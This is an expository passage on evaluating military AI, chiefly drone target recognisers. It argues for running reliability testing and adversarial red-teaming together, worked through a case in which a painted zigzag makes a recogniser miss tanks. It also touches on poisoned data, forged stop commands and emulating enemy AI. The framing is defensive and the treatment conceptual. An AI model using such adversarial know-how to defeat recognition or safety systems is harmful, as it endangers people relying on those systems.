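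The researchers demonstrated FAIREST with reduced visibility as the only disturbance and left cyberattacks to future work. The demonstration therefore supports using FAIREST to plan for accidental disturbances, but doesn't show that the same scheme also handles attacks.

An opponent could exploit a system's response to a problem. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence research, recommends cautious fallback behaviour for when a system loses its connection or its confidence drops. Suppose vehicles slow to walking pace whenever they can't see well. A reliability test would count this as a success because it prevents accidents in fog, but an enemy with smoke grenades can use it to slow the whole column under artillery fire.

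### Adding threats to hazard analysis

Safety engineers can use hazard analysis to look for such conflicts before any trial. They start from a harmful outcome and work backwards to its causes. To include threats, they ask whether an enemy could deliberately bring about each cause.

Suppose an armed drone hits a friendly vehicle only if its image model mislabels the vehicle and the vehicle's identification beacon also fails. If each happens by accident once in 100 encounters and the two are independent, the chance of a wrong attack is

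0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

An enemy who jams the beacon raises the chance to 1 in 100. If he also changes the vehicle's appearance in a way that fools the model 80% of the time, the chance rises to 80%. The two teams can therefore share a diagram of causes but need different probabilities.

The diagram also shows safeguards that an enemy could misuse. A remote stop command helps prevent accidents, but someone who can forge it can ground every drone. Engineers might require the command to carry a secret code, then check that an operator can still send it quickly enough. If separate teams tested for accidents and attacks, one could approve a stop command that an enemy can forge, while the other could approve a code that makes the command too slow to send.

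### One failing recogniser, two routes

Suppose a drone's target recogniser missed 5% of its targets in testing. In one week at the front, it misses 12 of 40 tanks that ground troops later confirm were there. Testers would have expected about two misses, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

| Step | If the cause is accidental | If the cause is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Save the evidence | Keep the images, sensor logs and exact software version | The same |
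| Reproduce the failure | Run the saved images through the same version | The same |
| Look for the cause | Compare weather, angle, mud and vehicle type | Also check for repeated markings, poisoned data and altered software |
| Explore further | Sample tanks in the new conditions | Have a red team design new attacks |
| Repair | Retrain on representative pictures or narrow the operating envelope | Retrain on hostile pictures or close the attacker's way in |
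| Retest | Repeat the old tests and add new samples | Repeat the old tests and add attacks designed against the repair |
| Report | Tell all users about the weakness | Tell users what to do, but restrict details of the attack |

Both routes start with the same two steps. The testers first rerun the model on the saved images. If it misses the same tanks again, they look for what those tanks have in common. Nine of the 12 missed tanks have a zigzag painted on the hull, and the other three are covered in mud. None of the 28 detected tanks has the zigzag. When the testers edit it out of the images, the model detects those nine tanks.

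This shows that the zigzag causes the misses, but not that anyone painted it to fool the drone. The pattern could be the enemy's new standard camouflage, in which case retraining on pictures of it may solve the problem for years. If the enemy chose it to defeat the recogniser, they will probably change it once the drone improves, so the red team should try other patterns before the new version enters service. The three muddy tanks need ordinary sampling in either case.

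After retraining, the reliability and adversary teams both have to test the same final version, because fixing one kind of failure may cause the other. Retraining the drone on painted zigzags may make it mistake striped civilian lorries for tanks, and retraining it on mud may weaken its resistance to paint. The commander needs to see both sets of results together.

These steps are a reason to run one programme with two teams. A common manager would control the software versions, failure records and repeat tests, and would give the commander a single assessment. The red team would keep its own budget, secrecy rules and timetable, and could report its findings without the manager's permission to the officials who approve the weapon. Without this independence, a joint programme could neglect attacks, as a single team might. No published trial appears to compare the two ways of organising the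 work, so this conclusion is based on the tasks involved rather than on measured results.

### Why adversary AI needs intelligence work

Neither route fits an enemy's AI. Testers can't sample its normal use or repair it, and a red team that attacks friendly software doesn't learn how good the enemy's drones are. Intelligence services first have to find out which systems the enemy has, how many, how they work and how it uses them, drawing on captured equipment, intercepted communications, spies and public sources. Testers can then build surrogates for those systems and try friendly defences against them. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* calls for investment in the means to emulate AI-enabled threats, alongside rigorous statistical analysis.

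Gaps in intelligence about an adversary can matter more than errors in testing. Suppose trials show precisely that a defence stops 90% of remotely piloted drones and 20% of autonomous ones. If analysts think that between 10% and 50% of the next wave will be autonomous, the defence will stop between 55% and 83% of all drones. A better estimate of the enemy's drone production would narrow that range, but further trials would barely change it.

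Developing attacks on opponents' AI still overlaps with red-teaming, and the National Academies committee wants red teams to help with it as well as with defences for American systems. But a red team can confirm that a pattern fools a Russian recognition system only if intelligence officers supply the Russian software or a good imitation of it.
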